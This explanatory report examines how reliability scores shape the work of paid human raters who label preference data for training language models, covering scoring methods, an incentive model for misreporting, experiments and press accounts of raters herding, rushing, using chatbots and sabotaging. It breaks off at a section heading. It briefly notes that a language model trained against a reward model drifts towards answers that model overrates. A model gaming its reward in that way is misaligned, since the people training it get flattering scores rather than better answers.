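# How annotators respond when reliability scores decide their assignments

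## How raters are scored and how scores decide their work

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to label data or judge which of two answers from a model is better. This report calls these people raters, though the research literature also uses annotator, labeler and crowd worker. Nobody can check every judgement, so the companies and the platforms that recruit raters keep a reliability score for each rater, a number meant to measure how far that person's answers can be trusted. The score affects routing, which is the choice of which raters get which tasks, how many, or any at all. Because raters' income depends on routing, they have a reason to give whatever answers they think will raise their scores, whether or not those answers make good data.

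### From one comparison to a trained model

Much of the work consists of preference comparisons. A rater reads a prompt, such as a question about treating a burn, then reads two answers from a model and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, shows an early screen from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on which the rater chats with the model and chooses between two candidate replies. Some screens offer a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Others offer eight points and no tie. How much better the rater judged an answer to be often goes unused, because the training step commonly keeps only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, but the rater still has to pick one.

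A laboratory often buys these comparisons from a vendor that manages the raters. The two sides agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. Lambert writes that a typical contract lasts about six weeks and a small one costs roughly $500,000, and expects the buyer to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The schedule leaves little time to find out why one rater's answers look odd.

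The labels then go into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from human judgements. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, sets out the standard mathematics. The first stage fits a reward model, a separate model that assigns each answer a number r. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

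P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A is 50 percent, and if A's reward is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained to write answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because otherwise it drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, so the same labels still affect the result.

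During training, each label pulls on the reward gap in proportion to how improbable the label was under the model. If A leads by 2 and the rater picks A, the pull is 0.12; if the rater picks B, it is 0.88, about seven times as strong. A dissenting label therefore has a lot of influence, even if the rater clicked at random rather than catching a mistake that everybody else missed. The formula has no term for who the rater was, so reliability scores are used to tell these cases apart.

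### Where the score comes from

Scores come most directly from gold questions, which are tasks the requester (whoever commissioned the work) already knows the answers to and mixes in to test raters. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* described how requesters could post tasks with known answers, score workers by comparing their responses with those answers, and admit only those who scored at least 80 percent. Mechanical Turk was for years the best-known marketplace for small online tasks, and many of the classic experiments on crowd workers ran there. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Gold questions suit tasks with a right answer, which many preference comparisons don't have.

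An agreement score avoids that problem by counting how often a rater's answers match those of other raters. It needs no answer key, but raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters each pick the first answer nine times in ten without reading anything. They will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest difference possible. The two raters in this example would get a kappa of zero.

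A third kind of score is based on a reviewer's grade. On Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for research studies and AI tasks, the researcher approves or rejects each submission. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, updated in March 2026, describes quality scores that change with these decisions and with researchers' reports. Such a score also reflects the reviewer's taste and mistakes.

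### Dawid–Skene estimation

The remaining source is a statistical method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It estimates how often each observer errs when nobody knows the truth, and their example was doctors assessing patients. Each rater's accuracy could be calculated from the true answers, and those answers could be inferred by weighting the raters' votes by accuracy, but neither is known at the start. The method therefore begins with a guess and alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the accuracies until the numbers settle.

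In a simplified example with three raters and six comparisons, each rater has a single accuracy, and A and B are equally likely to be right.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority | Chance the majority is right, first pass | After settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 98% | 93% |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | 98% | 93% |
| 3 | A | A | B | A | 93% | 93% |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | 93% | 93% |
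| 5 | A | B | B | B | 67% | 50% |
| 6 | A | B | A | A | 67% | 50% |

1. Treat the majority answer as true. Raters 1 and 2 each match it on five items of six, and rater 3 on four.
2. Turn those records into odds of being right: 5 to 1, 5 to 1, and 2 to 1.
3. Weigh each item again. On item 5, raters 2 and 3 back B with combined odds of 5 × 2 = 10, against rater 1's 5 for A. That is 2 to 1 for B, or 67 percent.
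4. Recompute the accuracies, counting each answer as right only to the extent that step 3 supports it. Rater 3 falls from 67 percent to 57.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing moves. Raters 1 and 2 end at about 79 percent and rater 3 at 50, which is a coin flip.

Rater 3's score falls because the majority count overstated how reliable rater 3 was. On items 5 and 6 the other two raters disagreed, so rater 3 matched the majority only by casting the deciding vote. On the four items where the other two agreed, rater 3 sided with them twice. Once the method removes the unearned credit, items 5 and 6 are ties between two equally good raters, whereas a plain majority vote would have recorded both as settled.

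The full version keeps a small table for each rater, with the chance of each answer given each possible truth, so it can pick out somebody who favours whichever answer comes first. It also estimates how common each true answer is. Real use needs far more than six items. The method assumes that every item has one right answer and that raters make their mistakes independently, and raters can break both assumptions. If raters 1 and 2 had produced these same answers by pasting the questions into the same chatbot, they would still score 79 percent, and an honest rater 3 would still be scored as guessing at random.

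### What platforms do with the score

Raters take entry tests before they get any paid work. DataAnnotation, which reports connecting more than 100,000 contractors with AI firms, uses a Starter Assessment. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the test usually takes about an hour and can't be retaken. Prolific also tests people already on its platform. Those who pass its two-part AI Task Assessment become "AI taskers" and can join studies that aren't open to other participants. They form a tier, a class of raters with its own supply of work. Mechanical Turk had a similar tier in its Masters qualification, which Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Selecting eligible workers* describes as a reward for superior performance over thousands of tasks.

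Other rules apply for as long as the rater stays. Prolific lets researchers restrict a study by approval rate, the share of a participant's submissions that researchers have approved. Small differences in this rate can matter because rejections are rare. Prolific puts the rejection rate across all its studies in 2025 at 0.5 percent. A rater with one rejection in fifty submissions has an approval rate of 98 percent and is excluded from any study that requires 99. At DataAnnotation, the score determines a rater's access to projects. Raters who do good work get access to more projects, and DataAnnotation warns that those who do poor work may lose access to future ones.

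As a last step, Prolific removes participants with too many rejections from its pool, and it does not let anyone it has banned rejoin. Joining another platform may also be hard if entry there is as selective as Prolific's. Prolific invites 13 percent of the people on its waiting list, and 55 percent of those pass the entry checks, so about seven in every hundred people on the list get in.

A score can also set how much a rater's vote counts towards the final label. Dawid–Skene estimation does this automatically. Neither DataAnnotation's FAQ nor Prolific's account of its quality system includes such a rule, and a buyer who weights votes after delivery doesn't need to tell the raters. Weighted voting also rarely appears in published research. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found it in five of 2,667 annotation tasks.

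### How much published studies disclose

That survey gives the best available picture of what researchers report about quality control. It covers 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in a journal and the main conferences of natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. A language model read the papers and filled in a fixed form for each task. On a separate set of 72 tasks, its entries matched the agreed human coding 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other (79.2 percent).

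| Reported for the task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of labels or raters after collection | 28% | 24% |
| Screening of crowd workers beforehand | 24% | 18% |
| Training of raters | 13% | 21% |
| Any agreement statistic | 34% | 42% |
| A method for settling disagreements | 23% | 24% |

Reported screening fell overall because crowdsourcing, the only kind of work counted as needing screening, fell from 47 to 25 percent of tasks over the same period. As a share of crowdsourced tasks, reported screening rose from about half to between 59 and 72 percent (the range is wide because some tasks used mixed pools). The fall in filtering may have the same cause, since papers that use crowd workers report filtering much more often than other papers do.

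The filtering figures are also the least reliable in the table. When two people coded the same paper for whether it reported filtering, they agreed 66 percent of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat a paper's silence on filtering as a gap in reporting, since the team may well have filtered its raters and left it out. A reader of most of these papers can't tell whether anybody scored the raters, let alone whether the raters knew about it. Studies that use raters to evaluate a model's output report less than studies that build a dataset, which is unfortunate because the evaluation studies closely resemble commercial preference work.

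Even less is publicly known about commercial practice. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Four reasons for the same answer

Suppose answer A is long and confident but gets a date wrong, while answer B is short and correct. A rater could choose A for at least four reasons.

The rater may have read both answers carefully and missed the wrong date, which is honest error. Or the rater may have seen the mistake, judged it minor, and found the fuller answer more useful overall, which is honest disagreement with anyone who puts accuracy first. The rater may also have picked the longer answer just for its length. This is low effort, which means answering without doing the work the task needs, whether by guessing, repeating one answer or copying. Finally, the rater may have read both answers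 and thought B better, but marked A because they expected other raters or the reviewer to choose it. Reporting what one expects others to say is a form of strategic reporting called herding.

A rater may choose A through honest error, honest disagreement, low effort or strategic reporting, and the score is the same in each case. The rater gains agreement credit if most others chose A, and loses a mark if the item was a gold question with B as its answer. The remedies differ, though. Training helps with honest error but not with honest disagreement, for which it is usually sensible to keep both views in the data or write clearer instructions about what matters more. Low effort calls for better pay, closer checks or different raters. Strategic reporting is partly the fault of the score, so if the rater is removed, the next one faces the same incentive.

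Rawat makes a related point about RLHF, that labelers may be inattentive or strategic and that the way a company elicits feedback determines which preferences it sees. Inattention and strategy can overlap in practice. A rater who works carefully on suspected gold questions and skims the rest is making a strategic choice about where to spend effort. In principle, the two differ in whether the rater formed a judgement and then reported a different one, which a single label can't show.

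### What raters know about their scores

Raters generally know that somebody is scoring them and roughly what is at stake, but they know much less about how the scoring works. Prolific advises participants to watch for attention checks, and its *How do I reject or return a submission?* tells researchers that rejections carry a penalty and that too many lead to removal. But participants cannot see which filters a researcher has applied, so a rater who falls just below an approval threshold may notice only that fewer studies appear. An empty dashboard at DataAnnotation is also hard to interpret, because the company says it can result from either low demand for the rater's skills or poor past performance.

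Prolific's *Why is my participant account on hold?* lists common causes of suspension, including a high number of rejections, but the company will not tell an individual which one applied. It says it keeps its specific checks secret because publishing them would help people get round them. An appeal can take four weeks or longer, and a decision to uphold the suspension is final.

This is a reasonable defence against fraud, but it leaves honest raters to guess whether the score rewards being right, agreeing with others or pleasing a reviewer. Some raters have described what they concluded. A rater who believes that agreement counts has a reason to give the answer they expect others to give, even if the platform scores something else.

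## When answering against one's own judgement pays

The strength of a rater's reason to answer against their own judgement depends on how likely their own answer is to earn credit, what the credit is worth, and how much they mind giving an answer they don't believe. A short calculation combines the three.

### The choice on a single item

Suppose a rater has read two answers, A and B, and thinks B is better. The platform will compare the rater's label with a reference, which may be a gold answer, the majority label from other raters or a reviewer's opinion. Let q be the rater's estimate of the chance that B matches the reference. Let v be how much one scored match is worth to the rater in future work. Let h be the rater's dislike of misreporting, measured as the smallest payment that would get them to mark A while believing B is better.

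Reporting B is worth qv on average. There are only two options, so A matches whenever B does not, and reporting A is worth (1 − q)v − h. Switching therefore pays when

(1 − 2q)v > h

Suppose that access to a better tier of projects is worth $400 to the rater over the coming months, and that one scored item changes the chance of keeping it by one percentage point. Then v is $4. If the rater gives B a 30 percent chance of matching, answering honestly is worth $1.20 and switching is worth $2.80, before counting h. The rater will therefore switch if h is less than the $1.60 difference.

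| Chance that the honest answer matches (q) | Gain from switching on a scored item | Average gain if the platform scores 5% of items and the rater can't tell which |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $3.20 | $0.16 |
| 0.30 | $1.60 | $0.08 |
| 0.45 | $0.40 | $0.02 |
| 0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.70 | −$1.60 | −$0.08 |

q concerns the reference, so a rater can be certain that B is correct and still put q at 0.3 because they expect most other people to miss the wrong date in A. This rarely happens with well-made gold questions, since a competent rater's honest answer is also their best guess at the key. Their q drops below one half only if they think whoever wrote the key made a mistake or wanted something different. With an agreement score, however, anyone who knows they hold a minority view has a q below one half, including the careful rater who caught an error that everyone else overlooked.

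On a scale with more than two points, even a rater who agrees with the majority about which option is better can gain by misreporting how much better it is. This happens when another answer is more likely to match than the honest one, by enough to outweigh h. A rater who thinks A is much better might expect only 20 percent of others to choose that end of a five-point scale, and 40 percent to choose "slightly better". If only exact matches count, moving one step towards the middle doubles the expected credit. The winner of the comparison stays the same, so a buyer who keeps only the winner would never notice, but a buyer who uses the strength of preference would get data that understates it.

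The right-hand column of the table shows why it matters whether raters can recognise the scored items. A rater bears h every time they misreport but collects the gain only when the item is scored. If 5 percent of items are scored at random, switching at q = 0.3 brings in 8 cents on average, so someone who would need 10 cents to misreport stays honest. If the same person recognises a scored item, switching brings in the full $1.60, so they misreport.

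Scoring every item wouldn't necessarily increase the temptation. If the score averages over twenty times as many answers, each answer moves it about a twentieth as far. Then v is 20 cents, and the gain from switching is again 8 cents.

The value of v also varies between raters. It is close to zero for someone whose score is far above any cutoff, and high for someone just below one. Raters act on what they believe v to be, and they have to guess it when platforms keep their formulas secret. A rater who wrongly thinks that one mismatch could end their access acts on a v of $400, and at q = 0.3 would switch unless h were above $160.

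### The price of care

Switching costs nothing except discomfort, whereas care takes time. Suppose that three extra minutes on each item would raise a rater's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90, that the reference is correct, and that the platform scores 5 percent of items. With v still at $4, care earns

(0.90 − 0.75) × 0.05 × $4 = $0.03 per item

If the rater could otherwise earn $15 an hour, the three minutes are worth $0.75, which is 25 times the three cents. At that rate, three cents pays for about seven seconds.

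Scoring more items doesn't close this gap by itself. Even if the platform scored every item and v stayed at $4, care would earn 60 cents, still less than it costs. At a 5 percent scoring rate, v would have to reach $100 for care to pay for itself. On an item the rater knows is scored, v needs to be only a little above $5. Raters who can spot the test questions may therefore find it worthwhile to be careful only on those.

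The 75-cent figure applies only if slow work costs the rater money, as it does with pay per item. A rater on hourly pay loses no wages by reading carefully, though it is still tedious. If the platform also tracks speed, slow work again costs the rater some money.

Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort it can't observe. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, apply it to preference comparisons. In one version of their model, the rater chooses the probability of judging an item properly, and otherwise flips a coin. If proper judgement is right 90 percent of the time, a rater with 75 percent accuracy is judging five items in eight and guessing the other three. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a related model in which each further gain in quality takes more effort than the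 last, so going from 95 to 96 percent is harder than going from 94 to 95. If pay depends on passing a test, a rater in Liu and colleagues' model who is well above the pass mark reduces effort towards it, since they would still pass.

On these numbers, a purely self-interested rater would skimp on reading long before bothering to second-guess the majority.

### Do raters respond to such incentives?

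Many raters work carefully even when the pay doesn't cover the effort, so pay can't fully explain their behaviour. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) reports the broadest test of what motivates them, an experiment in an online labour market that compared how fourteen social and financial incentive schemes affected accuracy on a content analysis task. Overall, workers did better than chance, but results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task.

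Accuracy improved under schemes that combined money with a reason to think about how other people would answer. Most of the other schemes had weak effects. Four of the fourteen schemes tied pay to performance, and Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) point out in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that only one of those four, which penalised raters whose answers disagreed with other people's, differed significantly from the control group. Raters in India did worse than raters in the United States under every scheme.

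The result for penalties is only limited evidence that agreement scores improve data. Shaw and colleagues tested fourteen schemes, so chance alone could be expected to produce a significant or nearly significant result. Even at face value, the result shows only that accuracy improved. When most people are right, a rater can become more accurate either by reading more carefully or by guessing what the others will say. Such guessing does damage on contested items, where the majority is wrong or there is no single right answer. Because the experiment measured accuracy, it can't show whether the penalty would have pushed raters away from a sound minority view.

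### Why the size of the bonus matters

The other financial schemes may have failed because the sums were tiny. Ho and colleagues note that the performance bonuses in that experiment were 3 cents on top of a 30-cent base payment. At $6 an hour, 3 cents pays for 18 seconds of extra work.

Ho and colleagues paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 typos. Some workers could also earn a $1 bonus by finding at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than workers offered no bonus. Paying workers an extra $1 regardless of quality had the same effect but cost more.

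The unconditional dollar helped even though workers would get it either way. Ho and colleagues attribute this to workers' fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject poor work, which denied the worker payment and lowered their approval rating. To test this explanation, the researchers told some workers that they would be paid if they found a single typo, and one appeared in the first few lines of every article. Among workers with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5, slightly more than the bonus had increased it. Raters' beliefs about rejection may therefore act as a performance incentive even on a platform that has never announced one.

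Extra pay also helps only when more effort can improve the work. Across four tasks, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses helped only where workers who spent longer did better work, and they suggest checking for that relationship before paying for performance. Preference comparisons probably vary in this respect. More time helps a rater catch a wrong date, but may do little for a choice between two equally accurate answers that differ in tone.

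Null results are also common. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people corrected labels suggested by an AI system, bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference to performance. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) reports that small accuracy bonuses did not change crowd workers' behaviour, even after the researchers raised them because a pilot had shown no effect. This is roughly what one would expect, given the time and effort that careful work takes. These results offer little reassurance to a platform whose scores control access to months of income, because workers there have far more at stake than a bonus of a few cents.

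The nearest evidence for subjective items is *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu, 2016), in which 1,135 Mechanical Turk workers each labelled the main emotion in ten tweets for 50 cents and a possible bonus of 10 cents. The bonus was the same for everyone, but the stated condition for earning it varied. Some workers read that their answers should show extra effort, others that their answers should satisfy the researchers' professors, agree with other workers, or "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel".

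The wording made no significant difference on tweets with an obvious emotion, but it did on sarcastic or confusing ones. On those, the wording that combined agreement and novelty produced the highest agreement between workers, and the appeal to effort produced the lowest. If workers had just been herding, the plain bonus for agreement should also have produced high agreement, yet Madjiheurem and colleagues don't list it among the wordings that significantly beat the appeal to effort.

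Their measure of correctness can't show whether workers thought harder about the tweet or about what other workers would answer. It counted a label as correct if it was among the most popular labels for that tweet, pooled over all the conditions, so either approach would have raised a worker's score.

### How explaining the incentives can backfire

To show that someone reported against their own judgement, a researcher has to know what that judgement was. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) solved this problem in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* by giving people the right answer and paying them to repeat it.

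Their participants were 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen stated the chance that it was red, for example eight in ten. The student then reported how likely it was that the urn was red. An honest student had only to copy the number. (Later guesses in each round, made after seeing balls drawn from the urn, required actual reasoning.)

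The payment rule was the binarized scoring rule, which economists regard as the state of the art for this purpose. If a student reports the probability r, the chance of winning an $8 prize is 1 − (1 − r)² if the urn is red and 1 − r² if it is blue. When the true probability of red is p, the overall chance of winning works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. Anyone who wants the prize therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. A rule with this property is called incentive compatible.

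Every student read that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the rule.

| What students learned about the payment rule | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
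| A verbal description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who had full information about an incentive for honesty made false reports at nearly twice the rate of students who had only the assurance. In the first group, 15 percent were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50 percent in the second. Students with full information who misreported tended to shift their reports towards 50 percent, but those with only the assurance did not.

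The payoffs suggest why students moved their reports toward 50 percent. When red has an 80 percent chance, an honest report wins the prize 96 percent of the time if the urn is red and 36 percent if it is blue. Reporting 70 percent instead wins 91 percent of the time if the urn is red and 51 percent if it is blue. Losing 5 points on red to gain 15 on blue looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. Some students reported 50 percent, and one explained that this guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

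Such mistakes also cost little. A report that is off by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. An earlier version of the study, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Belief Elicitation* (2020), puts the average value of honest reporting at $6.27 for a single prize, only 27 cents more than the $6.00 students could get by ignoring the question and answering 50 percent every time.

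The calculator, which showed that honesty was best, helped less than withholding the numbers. Its effect over all rounds was not statistically significant, though it appeared to remove the tendency to shift answers toward the middle. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 other people the same gambles with no mention of beliefs or honesty. Most failed to pick the gamble with the best overall chance, which suggests that the incentives themselves were the problem.

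Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in their *Replication Report* and confirmed the bias towards the middle. The problem also occurs under an older payment rule, the quadratic scoring rule, where Danz and colleagues found that 39.2 percent of reports were false with full information and 25.6 percent without it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review the wider literature in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular methods of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers.

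### How far the result carries over to raters

The students were hedging between two urns when they made false reports. They had no peers to match, so this was not herding. Raters can't hedge on a two-way preference comparison because it has no middle option. The closest parallels to the students' task are five-point scales with a tie in the centre and tasks that ask raters how confident they are. On those, a detailed explanation of the scoring might well lead to more hedged answers.

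A rater also has to form a judgement before reporting it, whereas the students had theirs printed on the screen. Danz and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating an older experiment on gender and competition, in which people estimated how they had ranked on an arithmetic task. When participants were not given details of the payment rule, men put their chance of having come first about 15 percentage points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer significant. The distortion affects beliefs that people form for themselves and is big enough to hide a real difference between groups. A company that compares the preferences of different groups of raters could miss such a difference for the same reason.

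The stakes were much lower than a rater's, at $8 a prize and about $20 for a session of a little over an hour. Higher stakes might make people work out the incentives properly or hedge more, but the experiment can't show which.

Danz and colleagues are uneasy about the obvious remedy, which is to tell people that honesty pays and withhold the formula. They would rather ask coarser questions and make the rewards differ more sharply, so that a false answer noticeably lowers what people can expect to earn. A two-way comparison is already about as coarse as a question can be. The assurance that honesty pays was true under the binarized scoring rule, but a platform that scores by agreement can't honestly tell raters that their best judgement will always earn the best score, because it won't for a rater with q below one half.

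Keeping quiet about the scoring may not work for long, either. Another 60 students began with only the assurance, then saw after each round the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two, and it reached the level of the fully informed group within four rounds. Raters get noisier feedback, through rejections and projects that appear or vanish, but they have months to interpret it.

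## What paid AI raters report doing

Journalists, a labour union and raters have published accounts of how paid AI raters respond when companies time them, grade them and drop them from projects. Raters in these accounts change answers to settle a disagreement, rush, hand work to chatbots and study what reviewers like. The accounts can show that these things happen, but rarely how often. Pressure to work faster comes up far more than pressure to agree.

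### Changing an answer to match

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies raters to Google for products including the chatbot Gemini. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reprints an article for which the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten of the firm's current and former workers. One, who joined in spring 2024, said she did preference comparisons, choosing the answer that best fitted the guidelines and rating it for violations. Other raters then received the same item, and if their ratings differed, they met to reach a consensus. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

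Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the people behind AI systems, told Bansal that those with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. Researchers also say that rating together can improve accuracy, and both can happen in the same meeting. Changing an answer corrects the data if one rater noticed a wrong date that the other missed, but it erases an honest disagreement if the two weighed completeness against accuracy differently. A buyer who receives only the final label can't tell which happened. A vendor that keeps each rater's answer from before the meeting can at least see how often people gave way and whether the same few people always prevailed.

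Unlike raters who herd by guessing what others will say, the GlobalLogic raters had already submitted their own judgements and knew the other person's answer. If the other rater refused to change that answer, adopting it guaranteed a match and ended the meeting. Bansal does not report that agreement affected anyone's score or future work, so the pressure may have come entirely from a colleague. After several such meetings, a rater might start giving the expected answer from the start, but none of the workers in the article describes doing so.

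### Racing the clock

One GlobalLogic rater had 30 minutes for each task when she joined and 15 minutes about six months later. Each answer was roughly 500 words, sometimes more. Reading two answers at an ordinary 240 words a minute takes a little over four minutes, so the shorter limit would leave about 11 minutes for checking facts and entering a rating, down from about 26. She told Bansal that the tighter limits made her question the quality of her work. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in autumn 2024, said managers first told her to put quality ahead of quantity, then questioned her about her speed. Two months later, she said, a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done".

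Speed targets can produce careless labels even where nobody keeps a reliability score. A buyer would see those labels as low effort, though the rater may have been working as hard as the timer allowed.

The widest evidence on time limits comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its suppliers, and the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of the respondents whose tasks had estimated times felt that the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey also suggests why few would risk missing a target. Median pay was $15 an hour, 86 percent of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and only 30 percent were paid for time when no tasks were available. Losing a project is harder on people in that position than on someone with savings. The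 main findings don't include an estimate of how many people skim.

Some raters respond to a time limit by hiding how long they take. For *You Could Be Next*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers, many of them at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI laboratories. Nearly all reported that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. Software called Insightful tracked their activity to the second. A former television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris saw colleagues admit on the company's Slack that they had gone over the target time on a task, and the next day those colleagues were gone. Chris began switching off the tracker while reading instructions, and worked unpaid whenever a task ran over.

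Hourly pay compensates raters for taking extra care only if they report the extra time. Somebody who spends five hours on a task with a target of three and a half, and records only the target, earns 70 percent of the advertised hourly rate. Hiding hours also makes the employer's records inaccurate. Ho and colleagues advise checking, before paying for performance, whether people who spend longer do better work. If careful workers hide their extra time, good work will appear to have taken no longer than bad work, and the target will look reasonable to whoever set it.

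### Rating unfamiliar subjects

Until December 2024, raters working on Gemini could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Google then told its contractors to stop allowing this, even on healthcare topics. Raters had to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One GlobalLogic "super rater", a grade that starts at $21 an hour, told Bansal that several questions a day were beyond him. Two recent ones required him to check accuracy in astrophysics and mathematics, where he had no knowledge.

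In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Without that training, even an honest rater can't form a sound judgement about the facts. They may choose whichever answer sounds more confident, and if several raters did this, they would agree with one another. The note that Google asked for helps only if it stays attached to the label.

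Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many aggregated data points and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". It had made the same point in an earlier statement about the skipping rule, which Android Authority reprints, and added that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. A rater who doesn't know physics can still judge whether an answer about physics is well laid out. In its reply to the Guardian, Google described how it uses the ratings but didn't dispute what the raters said about their work. Google also said that ratings help it measure how well its systems are working. If engineers use that measurement to choose between versions of a product, poor ratings can still affect what users get. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

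### Chatbots, spam and sabotage

Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta bought a 49 percent stake, ran a programme called Bulba Experts that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 report on the programme in the magazine Inc., which had obtained internal documents. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the company classed as spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a GPT model. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway. Some spammers the company caught came back using a VPN, which disguises where a person is connecting from. A former manager recalled that the department that allocated work sent 800 spammers to one team.

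A Scale spokesperson said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before anything reached customers. Both sides may be partly right, because Scale's memos about spam show that its staff were finding some, but not how much they missed.

These contributors can't easily be described as adapting to a reliability score. If people can return after a ban, they have little reason to protect a good record or fear a low score. Some of the bad work may also have been honest error. The former manager said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients required, and Casilli, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, accuses Scale of deliberately mismatching workers with tasks to justify low pay.

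As a countermeasure, Scale memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, according to Landymore. This would have shut out honest raters as well.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that companies fired people for it all the time too. Scale had advised supervisors to run submissions through a detection tool called ZeroGPT, but reviewers on the OpenAI projects have written instructions not to use such tools because they are unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. They must not tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would make AI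 use easier to hide.

Contractors also post examples on Slack and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But these answers are only colleagues' opinions, and people tend to post examples that already look suspicious, so they are weak evidence of how much of the work overall comes from chatbots. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

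The raters who admitted using chatbots did not mention agreement scores as the reason. One of Cox's contractors, who lost their job over it, said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. A retail expert who wrote prompts meant to defeat a model told Dzieza that the target time for her task had fallen from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and, because of the deadline, asked two chatbots how to word a prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then, in direct response to the checks, she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

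Most of this evidence concerns tasks that involve writing, where a reviewer can recognize a chatbot's style. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, then clicks on its choice, leaves no prose to examine. Much of the copying in preference comparisons may therefore not lead to dismissals for AI use, and controlled measurement is needed to find out how common this copying is.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. Someone who always rated this way would be right less than half the time on two-way comparisons with known answers, and should be easy to catch. If this contractor kept getting work, either the companies seldom tested them or ignored the results,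 or the contractor answered the test questions honestly.

### Learning what the reviewer wants

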